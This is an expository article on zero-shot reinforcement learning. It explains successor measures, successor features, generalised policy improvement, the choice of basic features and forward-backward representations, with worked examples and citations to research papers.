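# Zero-shot reinforcement learning: agents that carry out new tasks without further planning or learning

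## What a zero-shot reinforcement learning agent is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents making sequences of decisions. An agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns to maximize their total. Usually, the designers choose the reward before training, and the trained agent does one task. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent first learns about an environment without being given a task. Someone then specifies a task, usually as a rule for scoring the states of the environment, and the agent should carry it out well without further training or planning.

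### Reinforcement learning in outline

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis (Jeen, 2024), uses a thermostat as an example. The building's state might consist of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour. The agent chooses an action, such as a boiler setting, and a new state follows. One such step (state, action, next state) is a transition. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so the standard description of the environment's dynamics is a set of probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), for the next state s′ given the state s and the action a. A reward function r gives each state a number for how desirable it is, perhaps a high number at 22 °C and lower ones as the room's temperature moves away from that. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state.

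Heating takes time to work, so an agent that cared only about the next reward would do badly. Reinforcement learning therefore counts later rewards as well, but shrinks them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The Q-function of a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … ]

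Here s₁ is the next state, s₂ is the one after it, and E is the average over chance. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent that has the Q-function of the best possible policy can act well just by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

Agents learn Q-functions from transitions. The formula implies that the value of an action equals the reward in the next state plus γ times the value of the policy's action there. A learning algorithm can take one recorded transition, compare the two sides of that equation, and adjust its estimate of the Q-function (nowadays a neural network) to reduce the difference. Over many repetitions, information about the reward spreads backwards from the states that carry it to the states that lead there. The transitions are usually stored in a replay buffer, which the algorithm samples repeatedly.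 The policy that produced them, called the behaviour policy, can differ from the one being trained, because the transitions still accurately record what the environment does. An agent can also join the start of one recorded trajectory to the end of another to find a route that no single recorded trajectory contains. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from the buffer and does not interact with the environment until it is tested.

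Now suppose that the owner of the building wants 18 °C instead of 22. Every transition in the buffer is still correct, since the boiler and the walls have not changed, but the Q-function is now wrong because its values are sums of the old rewards. Nobody can tell from a total of 7 which states contributed to it, so the total can't be corrected for the new rewards. The agent has to attach new rewards to the buffer and learn its Q-function again. On hard problems, according to Jeen, agents typically need billions of interactions with their environment to learn. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) suspect that reinforcement learning is less widely used than computer vision and language processing partly because each agent is trained for one reward or a small family of them.

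### What other agents need when the task changes

Before anyone used the term "zero-shot agent" in its current sense, researchers had several ways to avoid full retraining, but each requires something when a new task arrives.

A model-based agent needs planning to carry out a new task. It learns a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and contains no reward. Given a new reward function, the agent can generate many random sequences of actions, run each through the model for some number of steps, add up the predicted rewards, carry out the first action of the best sequence, and repeat the process from the next state. This works with any reward function, but it requires a search at every step, and small prediction errors accumulate over long imagined trajectories. Touati and Ollivier note in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*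 (2021) that accurate trajectories over long periods have proved difficult to synthesise. Training a policy inside the model avoids the search, but the training must be repeated for every new task.

Multi-task agents avoid the search if the new task belongs to a family defined in advance. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) describes one built for a three-dimensional world in Minecraft. Each task combined a verb with an object, such as "pick up" and "pig", and the agent practised only some of the combinations. An ordinary version succeeded on 34.8% of the combinations it had not practised. The researchers then added a training objective that pushed the agent to treat the difference between "visit" and "pick up" as the same for every object, and success rose to 99.5%. This generalisation is impressive, but it is limited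 to the grid of verbs and objects. The agent's input cannot express a request to stay near the sheep while keeping off the ice. Even for lists of instructions within the grid, Oh and colleagues had to train a second network, a meta controller, to decide which subtask to perform when.

Goal-conditioned agents handle a more uniform family of tasks, each of which is to reach a given state. The policy receives the goal as an extra input. A well-known way to train it is to take a recorded trajectory, treat the state where it ended as if it had been the goal all along, and reward the agent for getting there. Once trained, the agent needs only the goal and can act at once. Ollivier (2025) writes in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* that if all future tasks were of this sort, there would arguably be no need for zero-shot reinforcement learning. But some tasks have rewards spread over many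 states, so a single goal state can't describe them. Examples are fetching an object while avoiding a certain area, and running at a steady speed.

Unsupervised skill discovery does not use a family of tasks. The agent learns a set of behaviours without external reward, typically with an objective that encourages them to differ, so that the states it visits reveal which behaviour it is running. After training, the agent has no way to map a reward function to the right behaviour, so each new task requires training another controller to choose and combine the skills, usually over many episodes. Touati and colleagues add that the skills perform poorly when used without modification. They also note that the "unsupervised" label is disputed for some of these methods, because training used signals from the ends of trajectories that correlate with the later task in common test environments. Results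 drop sharply without those signals.

### The definition

Touati and Ollivier asked whether, in an environment with no reward information, one can learn and store a compact object that gives the optimal policy for any reward function specified later, with very little extra computation. They called an agent that can do this "controllable", though "instructable" is perhaps the plainer word, since its task is given after training and can change without retraining.

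Touati, Rapin and Ollivier proposed the definition that Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, quote as the most popular formulation. The agent observes transitions without rewards and computes from them a compact representation of the environment. Once it is given a reward function, it must produce a good policy from that representation "via only elementary computations without any further planning or learning". Ideally, the policy should do about as well as an ordinary agent trained on the same transitions with the rewards of that task attached. The standard is relative to the data, so a zero-shot agent does not fail it merely because poor data limits both agents.

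In practice the elementary computation is usually an average or a linear regression. It compresses the reward function into a short list of numbers, the task vector z, which the agent uses to select one policy from a family it learned beforehand. The two best-known methods, successor features and forward-backward representations, work this way.

The agent can receive the reward function as a formula, such as 1 at a known goal state and 0 everywhere else, or as a fairly small set of samples, each consisting of a state and its reward. Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for the formula and call the samples "few-shot, zero-planning". In machine learning, a "shot" is a worked example of the new task, and a state with its reward is such an example, even if the agent only does a quick calculation with it. By that standard, most of their own tests were few-shot, since they specified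 the tasks with 10,000 reward samples, except in a maze where they gave the agent its goal directly. Later writers mostly use "zero-shot" for both.

Bagot and colleagues point out that using reward samples assumes somebody can state the reward of a batch of states before the agent starts. If the reward is a user's reaction or the price of electricity, it may become known only as the agent acts. Touati and Ollivier acknowledged in 2021 that with a black-box reward, the agent would have to go back and explore for a while. Bagot and colleagues propose letting the pretrained agent do that exploring with the policies it already has. At each step, an algorithm picks the task vector that is expected to yield either a high reward or much new information about the reward, while the policies stay frozen. So far they have tried it on a nine-by-nine grid. It is a sensible extension, but an agent that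 has to discover its task by trial and error no longer fits the original definition of zero-shot reinforcement learning.

### Why the hard part is scale

Touati and colleagues note that zero-shot reinforcement learning would be trivial with unlimited computation. One could list every possible reward function to some chosen precision, compute and store the best policy for each, and look up the right policy when given a task.

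Listing every reward function is impractical even in a small environment. A grid of 100 cells, where the reward in each cell has one of ten levels, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions. Many of them share a best policy, but listing policies instead hardly helps, because with four possible moves per cell there are about 10⁶⁰ policies. In a continuous environment, such as one described by a robot's joint angles and speeds, the list would be too long to complete at any useful precision.

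The real requirement is therefore that the method scales. Ollivier describes the lookup table as the case where the task vector, z, is the reward function itself, which has infinitely many components in a continuous space. A practical z is finite (Touati and colleagues used 50 numbers for most of their environments and 100 for the maze), so different reward functions must share a z and therefore a policy. For Ollivier, the entire question is which ones to group. He also proves that the best single policy for a group is the one that is optimal for the average of its reward functions, weighted by how likely each is to come up. Little is lost if similar behaviour is optimal for all of them, but if one rewards the left-hand room and another penalises it, the policy may work well for neither.

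Compression could plausibly work because tasks in one environment are related. For example, learning to go from a to c overlaps with learning to go from a to b and from b to c. A scalable method has to use these relationships, and the lookup table doesn't.

### Where "zero-shot" ends

The definition bars learning and planning and allows "elementary" computation, but many computations don't clearly fall on either side. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) try to specify which are allowed. They first explain that learning and planning are both barred because a zero-shot agent may only extract policies that its learned representation already contains. Further training brings in new data at test time, and planning uses a world model to assemble new behaviour, so both produce policies that were not in the representation.

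Under the "instant extraction" standard, the computation needed to obtain a policy must not grow with the number of policies that the representation encodes. An agent that stores a thousand policies and evaluates every one of them to find the best for each new reward fails this standard, because doubling the number of stored policies doubles the work. An agent with a single network that takes z as an input meets it, since it does one calculation however many behaviours the network holds.

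Fourteen of the sixteen methods that Di Ventura and colleagues tabulate meet the strict standard of instant extraction. One of the remaining two compares the values of its stored policies as it acts, and the other solves a constrained optimisation problem for each new reward. Both only select among behaviours that the agent already has, and researchers commonly accept them as zero-shot. Di Ventura and colleagues do not exclude them, because they treat instant extraction as the strict end of a scale with a fuzzy region beyond it. They acknowledge that they cannot say at what point a search stops being zero-shot.

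That caution seems right, because the criterion measures only how computation grows with the number of policies. A regression over 10,000 labelled states counts as instant, since its computation depends on the number of samples instead. To find the right policy without a search, the agent must learn during training which policy suits which reward function, so it has to practise on invented rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a method that uses no rewards must search to guarantee an optimal policy. "Reward-free" training in the definition therefore means that the data contain no rewards and the later tasks are unknown, though most of these agents do train on invented rewards.

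Some methods are clearly not zero-shot, because they learn from new data about the task. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) starts with a zero-shot policy from a behavioural foundation model, which is a pretrained agent that holds many policies. It then improves that policy over a handful of episodes in the environment by searching for a better task vector, z. One version also trains a small extra network to correct the errors introduced by compressing the reward function into z.

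### The same environment, a new task

Only the reward function varies between tasks, while the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor are the same in training and in use. "Zero-shot" also has another established meaning in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for agents that face different instances of an environment after training, with no extra practice on them. Its example is a set of video games in which the agent trains on 200 generated levels and then faces the full range of levels, usually with the same goal throughout.

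Jeen's thesis uses the word for both problems and separates them with the thermostat. Changing the target from 22 °C to 18 °C is a new task. Moving the controller from a house to an office block with the target still at 22 °C is a change of dynamics, because the office block warms and cools differently. An agent that copes with a new task may still fail when the dynamics change. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that agents built on forward-backward representations cannot produce reasonable policies when the dynamics change, and that policies for different dynamics interfere with one another inside the representation. When they added a component that estimates which dynamics the agent is facing, returns were up to twice those of the comparison methods.

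## Predicting the future separately from the reward

An agent can predict which states it will visit, and how often, and attach rewards to those states later. The same prediction can be reused for every task, whereas a learned total of future rewards no longer applies once the rewards change. Successor features and forward-backward representations both start from this idea.

### Counting visits

Take an environment with a finite number of states, and fix a policy. For a starting state s and a first action a, the successor measure M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of later visits to the state s′:

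M(s, a, s′) = E[ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ 1(s₂ = s′) + γ² 1(s₃ = s′) + … ]

The symbol 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The next state, s₁, has a weight of 1, and each further step multiplies the weight by γ. Since the agent is always in exactly one state, the counts for all states add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

The Q-function follows from M with a little rearrangement. The reward at step t is r(s_t). It equals the sum, over every state s′, of 1(s_t = s′) times r(s′), because only the term for the state that the agent is actually in differs from zero. Putting this sum into the definition of the Q-function and collecting the terms for each state gives

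Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′,

or Q = M r for short. Here M is a table with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each state, and r is a list with one reward per state. The dynamics and the policy determine M, and the reward plays no part in it. For a fixed policy, Q is therefore linear in the reward: the Q-function for the sum of two reward functions is the sum of their Q-functions. This does not hold for the Q-function of the *best* policy, since the best policy itself changes with the reward.

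An agent can learn M in the same way as it learns a Q-function, because M has a Bellman equation of its own (a Bellman equation relates a prediction at one step to the prediction at the next):

M(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) + γ E[ M(s₁, a₁, s′) ]

The policy picks the action a₁ in s₁. Each column of M is the Q-function for a reward of 1 at one state and 0 everywhere else, so the agent can learn all the columns from recorded transitions without rewards.

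The idea goes back to *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993), which called the finite version the successor representation. Dayan wanted to describe states so that what an agent learns about one carries over properly to others, rather than to build an agent for many tasks. Dayan proposed giving two states similar descriptions if similar states follow them. Two spots on either side of a wall are close together on a map, for example, but an agent soon visits different places depending on which one it starts from. Dayan showed that temporal difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one made a step later, can produce such descriptions, and illustrated this with a navigation task.

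In a continuous environment, the chance of landing on any exact state is usually zero. The successor measure therefore gives a discounted count of visits to each region of states instead of each state, and the sum in Q = M r becomes an integral.

### Why one policy's predictions are not enough

An agent cannot solve every new task by learning M once, multiplying it by the new reward and taking the action with the highest value. A very small environment shows why. From state 0, the agent can stay, go to state 1 or go to state 2. It can never leave state 1 or state 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and under the policy the agent always goes from state 0 to state 2.

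| First action in state 0 | Discounted visits to states 0, 1, 2 | Value for rewards (0, 1, 3) | Value for rewards (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1, 0, 9 | 27 | 2 |
| Go to 1 | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to 2 | 0, 0, 10 | 30 | 0 |

If the agent stays, its next state is 0, which gives state 0 a count of 1. The policy then moves it to state 2, where it remains, so state 2 has a count of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. In the other two rows, the agent spends every later step in a single state, so that state has the full count of 10.

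With rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for the three states, going to state 2 has the highest value, 30, and is the best choice. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the highest value in the table is 10, for going to state 1. But an agent that stayed in state 0 forever would collect 2 at every step, a total of 20. The table gives staying a value of only 2 because that value is calculated for an agent that stays once and then follows the old policy to state 2.

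All nine counts in the table are correct predictions, but for a policy that suits a different task. The agent can only use them to work out what happens if it departs from that policy for one step. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that data covering every state and action do not remove this limit. The agent could learn the counts for its new policy, "go to 1", and then improve on that policy, but this would be further training. To behave well for any reward without further training, it needs predictions for many policies.

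### Successor features

A table of visits to every state also becomes too large in any realistic environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the prediction shorter by describing each state with a list of d numbers, the basic features φ(s). In a room full of objects, one feature might be 1 when the agent picks up a ball and 0 otherwise, and another might do the same for hats. A task is then a list of d weights, the task vector z, and the reward is the weighted sum

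r(s) = φ(s)·z = φ₁(s) z₁ + … + φ_d(s) z_d

With a weight of 1 for balls and −1 for hats, the agent's task is to collect balls and avoid hats. Barreto and colleagues compare changing the weights to an animal's shifts between hunger and thirst, and to changes in the prices of a factory's goods while its production line stays the same.

The successor features of a policy are the discounted sum of the basic features that the agent expects to meet:

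ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ]

Multiplying both sides by z turns each φ(s_t) into a reward, so Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·z. This is the identity Q = M r again, with d numbers in place of one number per state. If φ has one feature for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is a row of M. Successor features also obey a Bellman equation, ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γ ψ(s₁, a₁)]. Learning them amounts to learning d Q-functions in parallel, each with one basic feature as its reward.

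### Combining stored policies

Successor features make it cheap to evaluate an old policy on a new task, since the agent only has to multiply two short lists. Barreto and colleagues use this to combine several policies. Suppose the agent has trained n policies on n different tasks and has stored the successor features ψ₁, …, ψ_n. When it receives a new task z, it acts by the rule

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of ψ_i(s, a)·z for any stored policy i

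They call this generalised policy improvement. The agent repeats the comparison in every state instead of following one stored policy throughout, so it may act on one policy's predictions in one room and on another's in the next.

The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. Let Q_max(s, a) be the highest value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a and then, in the next state, picks the action with the highest Q_max. That action's Q_max is at least the value of continuing with any stored policy. So the expected reward for a, plus the expected discounted Q_max of the next action, is at least Q_max(s, a). The same argument applies to every later step. Each repetition multiplies the contribution of the stored values by γ, so in the limit only the new policy's own value remains. If the stored Q-functions are wrong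 by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

Suppose the agent in the three-state environment stores the two policies "go to 1" and "go to 2", and the rewards are (2, 1, 0). Staying once and then going to state 1 gives the counts (1, 9, 0), worth 11, while going to state 1 straight away is worth 10. So the agent stays in state 0, where it makes the same comparison at the next step and stays again. It collects 20 in total, although the stored policies are worth only 10 and 0.

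Combining stored policies doesn't always work so well. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a traveller who arrives in a new city wanting some mixture of coffee and food. The traveller knows the best coffee shop, which has no food, and the best restaurant, which has no good coffee. Other places serve both, but finding them takes research, which carries a small penalty. The agent has two stored policies, one for wanting only coffee and one for wanting only food, and both go straight to a known place. Suppose the traveller wants both equally, with a weight of about 0.71 on each. Either known place is then worth 0.71, while a place that serves both equally well is worth 1 minus the penalty. But under either stored policy, the traveller would still go to the coffee shop or the restaurant after doing the research. The agent therefore predicts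 that research would only reduce its reward, and never does it. The combined policy is no worse than the stored ones, as the theorem guarantees, but for most mixtures of preferences it is not the best.

Barreto and colleagues also bound how far from the best it can be. If the agent stored optimal policies for the tasks z₁, …, z_n and knows their successor features exactly, its loss on a new task z is at most

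2 φ_max / (1 − γ) × (the distance from z to the nearest z_i)

where φ_max is the greatest length of φ(s). An agent that has practised a similar task will therefore do reasonably well. With γ = 0.95 and φ_max = 1, for example, a task at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest stored one costs at most 4, when the largest total that any task vector of length 1 allows is 20. One could in principle store enough policies to have one near every possible task. But covering all task vectors of length up to 1 to within 0.1 takes at least 10^d policies, and 10⁵⁰ for 50 features is no better than the lookup table of all tasks.

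The experiments that accompanied these theorems were about learning new tasks faster. In one, an agent moved through four rooms containing three classes of object, and the rewards for the classes changed at random 250 times. Using successor features and generalised policy improvement, the agent earned more than double the average return of a method that reuses old policies without these techniques. It kept learning during each task. A second experiment was closer to zero-shot use. A simulated arm with two joints trained to reach four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others for which it had no dedicated policy. However, the basic features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had effectively told the agent what its test tasks would be.

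### A network for the whole family of policies

Borsa and colleagues replaced the stored library with one network, ψ(s, a, z), which takes the label of a policy as an extra input. This requires some way of labelling policies, and they use rewards as the labels. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy. Conversely, any policy that always picks the same action in the same state is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 0 for the actions it picks and a penalty for all others. If tasks are weighted sums of basic features, the label is just the task vector. The family of policies is

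π_z(s) = the action a with the highest value of ψ(s, a, z)·z

where ψ(s, a, z) holds the successor features of π_z itself. The vector z appears twice in this formula. As an input to the network it selects the policy whose future the network predicts, and as a list of weights it converts that future into a value. Borsa and colleagues call the result universal successor features. The agent can also use two different vectors: ψ(s, a, z)·z′ is the value of the policy for task z when the actual task is z′.

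The definition is circular, since the policy depends on the successor features and the successor features depend on the policy. Ordinary Q-learning has the same circularity and deals with it in the same way, by starting from a random network and correcting it in small steps. At each step, the learning algorithm draws a transition (s, a, s₁) from the replay buffer and a random z. It works out which action π_z would currently take in s₁, and then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

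‖ ψ(s, a, z) − φ(s₁) − γ ψ̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) ‖²

Here ψ̄ is a slowly changing copy of the network, which keeps the target fairly steady. The agent can train on any transition for any z, so it can learn about policies it has never run. When actions are continuous, as with the torques in a robot's joints, the agent can't compare them all, so Touati and colleagues train a second network to output the best one.

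Touati and colleagues also simplify the loss. The policy π_z depends only on the single number ψ(s, a, z)·z, so they multiply everything by z before squaring:

( ψ(s, a, z)·z − φ(s₁)·z − γ ψ̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z)·z )²

The simplified loss is ordinary Q-learning with the invented reward φ·z, for a new random z each time. It trains the network to evaluate each policy only on its own task, whereas the original loss trains it to evaluate every policy on every task. The simplified loss improved performance in experiments. However, the agent can no longer rely on ψ(s, a, z)·z′ to evaluate the policy for z on a different task z′, which generalised policy improvement requires.

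### When the policy is optimal

The main theorem about universal successor features applies to rewards in the span of φ, meaning those that are exactly weighted sums of the basic features. If r(s) = φ(s)·z for some z, and the network satisfies the definition above exactly, then π_z is an optimal policy for r.

The proof starts from the definition of ψ(s, a, z) as the expected discounted sum of φ under the policy π_z. Multiplying by z turns the sum of features into a sum of rewards, so ψ(s, a, z)·z is the Q-function of π_z for the reward r. By definition, π_z picks the action that maximizes ψ(s, a, z)·z, so it always takes the best action according to its own Q-function. No one-step change can improve such a policy, which makes it optimal by a standard result in reinforcement learning.

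The policy π_z must choose the best action according to its own values. In the three-state environment with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, "stay for ever" is the only one of the three policies that does this. Its values for the three actions are 20, 10 and 0, which favour staying. The values of "go to 2" favour state 1, and those of "go to 1" favour staying (11 against 10). Training has to find a policy that meets this condition in advance for every z.

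In practice the network is never exact. Borsa and colleagues split the possible loss into the distance between the new task and the task whose policy the agent uses, and the error in that policy's successor features. If the agent queries the network with the new task, the distance is zero, but the network may be inaccurate at a z far from those it was trained on. If the agent uses generalised policy improvement over the training tasks, the predictions are more reliable but the policies fit the new task less well.

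They measured this trade-off in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each training task rewarded one type of object. The test tasks mixed the four types, and some penalised an object, which no training task had done. All the agents did quite well without further learning, and those with successor features clearly beat networks that took the task as an input but did not separate φ from ψ. When z was sampled close to the four training tasks during training, combining the four trained policies worked better than querying the new task directly. Sampling z from a wider range made the direct query almost as good. So an agent that relies on a single query, as most zero-shot agents do, depends heavily on practising a broad enough range of invented tasks.

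A reward outside the span of φ adds another loss, because the agent has to use the nearest reward it can express, which it finds by linear regression of r onto φ. If the two rewards differ by at most δ in any state, the values they give any policy differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). This error can make the best policy look worse than it is and another look better, so the agent can lose up to 2δ/(1 − γ), in addition to any loss from errors in ψ. Di Ventura and colleagues derive this bound and call the underlying difficulty the "curse of φ".

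### What the basic features have to express

The theorem assumes that someone has already chosen φ. For a single known task, the choice is trivial because the reward itself can be a feature. An agent that doesn't know its future tasks can't choose φ this way. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) lists where φ comes from as one of two fundamental questions that anyone using universal successor features must answer.

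One feature per state would put every reward in the span, but it brings back the full table of visits. Touati and colleagues give an example where far fewer are enough. The environment is a ring of n states, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and the agent can move one step left or right. Two features suffice to reach any state on the ring:

φ(s) = ( cos(2πs/n), sin(2πs/n) )

If n = 8 and the data cover the ring evenly, regressing the reward for a goal state g onto these features gives z = φ(g)/4. The agent then works with a reward equal to a quarter of the cosine of the angle between s and g.

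| Steps from the goal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the user asked for | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best fit with two features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.25 |

The fitted reward approximates the goal reward poorly, but it falls steadily with distance from the goal g, so the best policy for it is to take the shortest way round to g. That is also the best policy for the reward the user asked for, so the agent behaves optimally even though the goal reward lies outside the span of the features. Being in the span is therefore sufficient for an optimal policy, but not necessary. The saving in features grows quickly with the size of the environment. On a 100 by 100 grid that wraps around at the edges, four such features are enough for all 10,000 goals.

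The same two features fail on other tasks, such as visiting either of two opposite states on the ring, 0 or 4. The task vectors for the two goals, φ(0)/4 and φ(4)/4, point in opposite directions, so their sum is z = 0 and every action has a value of zero. To represent a reward with two peaks, the agent would need another pair of features, a sine and cosine with twice the frequency.

Plain coordinates also fail as basic features. In a square room, the coordinates (x, y) describe the agent's position completely, but the only rewards in their span have the form ax + by. Such a reward is a tilted plane, and its highest point in the room is always at a wall or a corner, so it cannot represent the task of going to the middle. Adding x² + y² as a third feature would solve this in an empty room, because the negative squared distance to any goal is a weighted sum of the three features plus a constant.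 Even when φ describes the state completely, it can represent a task's reward only if that reward is *linear* in φ. Touati and colleagues suspect that this is why features trained to reconstruct or predict states failed in their maze, where the state was already (x, y).

Adding features can reduce one source of error while increasing another. Di Ventura and colleagues computed every source of error exactly in a grid of 104 cells divided into four rooms. Each basic feature indicated whether the agent was in a certain block of cells. With more and smaller blocks, the error from misfitting the reward eventually fell to zero, but the error in the universal successor features grew because the network had to cover a larger space of tasks. Training φ and ψ with separate objectives can also cause problems, because features that express many rewards may have successor features that are hard to learn.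 Forward-backward representations and some newer methods avoid this by learning the features and successor features together.

### Features that follow the dynamics

Even x, y and x² + y² are questionable features once the room has walls. A spot just across a wall from the goal is close in straight-line distance but may be many steps away, and an agent with a distance-based reward might earn the most reward by waiting on the wrong side. Better features would change gradually along the paths the agent can take, as Laplacian eigenfunctions do.

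The Laplacian compares the value of a function at one state with its average value one step later. For a function f on the states, and for the policy that collected the data, it is

(Lf)(s) = f(s) − E[ f(s₁) ]

An eigenfunction is a function that L multiplies by a constant, so that Lf = λf. If λ is small, f changes little from one step to the next. For an agent that moves left or right at random on the ring of eight states, the average of cos(2πs/8) over the two neighbours of s is 0.71 times its value at s, so λ is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The sine has the same λ. A wave that goes round twice as fast has λ = 1, and one that alternates between +1 and −1 has λ = 2. Apart from constants, for which λ is 0, the cosine and sine have the smallest λ, and they are the two features that solved every goal-reaching task on the ring. In a building with two rooms and a narrow door, the non-constant eigenfunction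 with the smallest λ would be nearly constant within each room and change sharply at the door.

An agent can learn such features without building the Laplacian explicitly. Touati and colleagues train a network φ to reduce

E‖ φ(s) − φ(s₁) ‖² + c · E[ (φ(s)·φ(s′))² − ‖φ(s)‖² − ‖φ(s′)‖² ]

where s and s₁ are consecutive states in the data, s′ is an unrelated state drawn at random, and c is a positive weight. The first part makes the features of consecutive states similar. On its own it would have a trivial solution, which is to give every state the same features. The second part rules this out by keeping the features uncorrelated and equal in average size. The calculation treats a step from s to s₁ like a step from s₁ to s, so strictly it finds the eigenfunctions of a symmetrised Laplacian.

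The features depend on both the environment and the policy that collected the data, because that policy determines which states tend to follow one another. They were the only reliable choice of the ten that Touati and colleagues tested for successor features. At the time, nobody had a precise theory of why slow features should lead to good policies on later tasks.

### Which features are best

*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) supplied part of that theory. Ollivier chooses a distribution of future tasks, works out how well an agent with given basic features would do on average, and finds the features that maximise that average. The paper covers three kinds of random task. One gives every state an independent random reward, another rewards a single random goal, and the third places rewards and penalties of random size at a random number of states. Surprisingly,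 the same features are best for all three.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the agent is penalized, in proportion to a large constant T, for departing from a reference policy, typically the one that collected the data. Its final policy therefore stays close to the reference policy, and the theorems hold up to an error that shrinks like 1/T². The agent needs only the reference policy's successor features, which it uses to estimate the value of each action for the new task and make the better actions somewhat more likely. The three-state example showed that one policy's predictions can be very inaccurate for an agent that abandons that policy, but here the penalty prevents large departures.

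Under this assumption, a reward matters only through its effect on the advantage, which is the difference between an action's value and the average value of the actions in the same state. Adding 5 to the reward everywhere raises all values equally and changes no decision, so a basic feature that represents a constant reward is wasted. The best features are the reward functions that produce the largest advantages for their size.

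This condition has a simple form when the environment is deterministic and γ is close to 1. Let M be the successor measure of the reference policy between state-action pairs, and let M* be the corresponding measure with time running backwards. The best features are then the eigenfunctions of M + M* with the largest eigenvalues, which capture slow, long-range variation in the reward. Laplacian features also capture slow variation, but they come from P + P*, which combines single steps forwards and backwards.

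The two sets coincide if the process is reversible, meaning that every transition is as common in one direction as in the other. A random walk on the ring is reversible, but a moving body whose velocity is part of its state never is, because returning to the previous state would require reversing the velocity in a single action. For simulated robots, Laplacian features are therefore close to the best ones but not the same, and Ollivier suggests that this closeness may explain why they do well in tests. The preference for slow features also depends on the discount factor. When γ is close to 0, the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its actions, and the best features are those that vary fastest.

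Ollivier also proves that an agent can't select features by trying several versions of φ and keeping the one whose estimated Q-functions come closest to satisfying the Bellman equation. For the first two kinds of task, the average squared error in that equation equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features, whichever features they are. Fifty useful features therefore give the same error as fifty useless ones, even if the agent computes it on the rewards it will later face.

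It is an open question how far these results apply to agents whose actions differ greatly from those in their data, and Ollivier's paper gives no algorithm for learning the best features. The three kinds of task are also deliberately uninformative. People rarely ask for rewards that look like random noise, and someone who knows roughly what an agent will have to do may well choose better features than those derived without any assumptions about the task.

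## Forward-backward representations

An agent that relies on successor features needs basic features, which have to be learned with a separate objective. The forward-backward (FB) method avoids this step by directly compressing the successor measure, the discounted count of future visits to every state, for a whole family of policies. This produces the basic features as a by-product. Touati and Ollivier proposed the method in 2021, and Touati and colleagues later adapted its training to continuous actions and improved the loss.

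### Splitting the successor measure in two

In an environment with 10,000 states and four actions, the table M of future visits for a single policy has 40,000 rows, one for each pair of state and action. It has 10,000 columns, one for each later state, which makes 400 million entries. FB represents each row and each column with its own list of d numbers. To estimate an entry, it multiplies the row's list and the column's list term by term and adds up the results, an operation called the inner product. With d = 50, the lists contain only 2.5 million numbers in total.

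Two neural networks produce the lists. The forward representation F(s, a, z) summarises where the policy π_z goes after taking action a in state s. The backward representation B(s′) summarises how an agent can get to s′. Training aims for

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where M is the successor measure of π_z and ρ(s′) is the share of the state s′ in the training data. The product F·B therefore measures how often the policy will visit s′ compared with how often s′ occurs in the data. With γ = 0.98, its average over the data is 1/(1 − γ) = 50, so a value of 100 means that the policy visits s′ twice as often as the data do. Only F depends on the policy. Every policy in the family shares the same B.

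The factorisation also yields a formula for the task vector. For any reward function r, the Q-function of π_z is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all states s′. Substituting the factorisation and taking F out of the sum gives

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = E[ r(s′) B(s′) ]

and the average runs over the states in the training data. To compress a reward function, the agent averages B over its data, weighting each state by its reward. If the only rewarded state is a goal g, then z_r is B(g) times a positive number, and the agent can ignore the number because scaling a reward does not change the best policy.

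The policies are still undefined at this point, and Touati and Ollivier define them by the same trick as universal successor features:

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest value of F(s, a, z)·z

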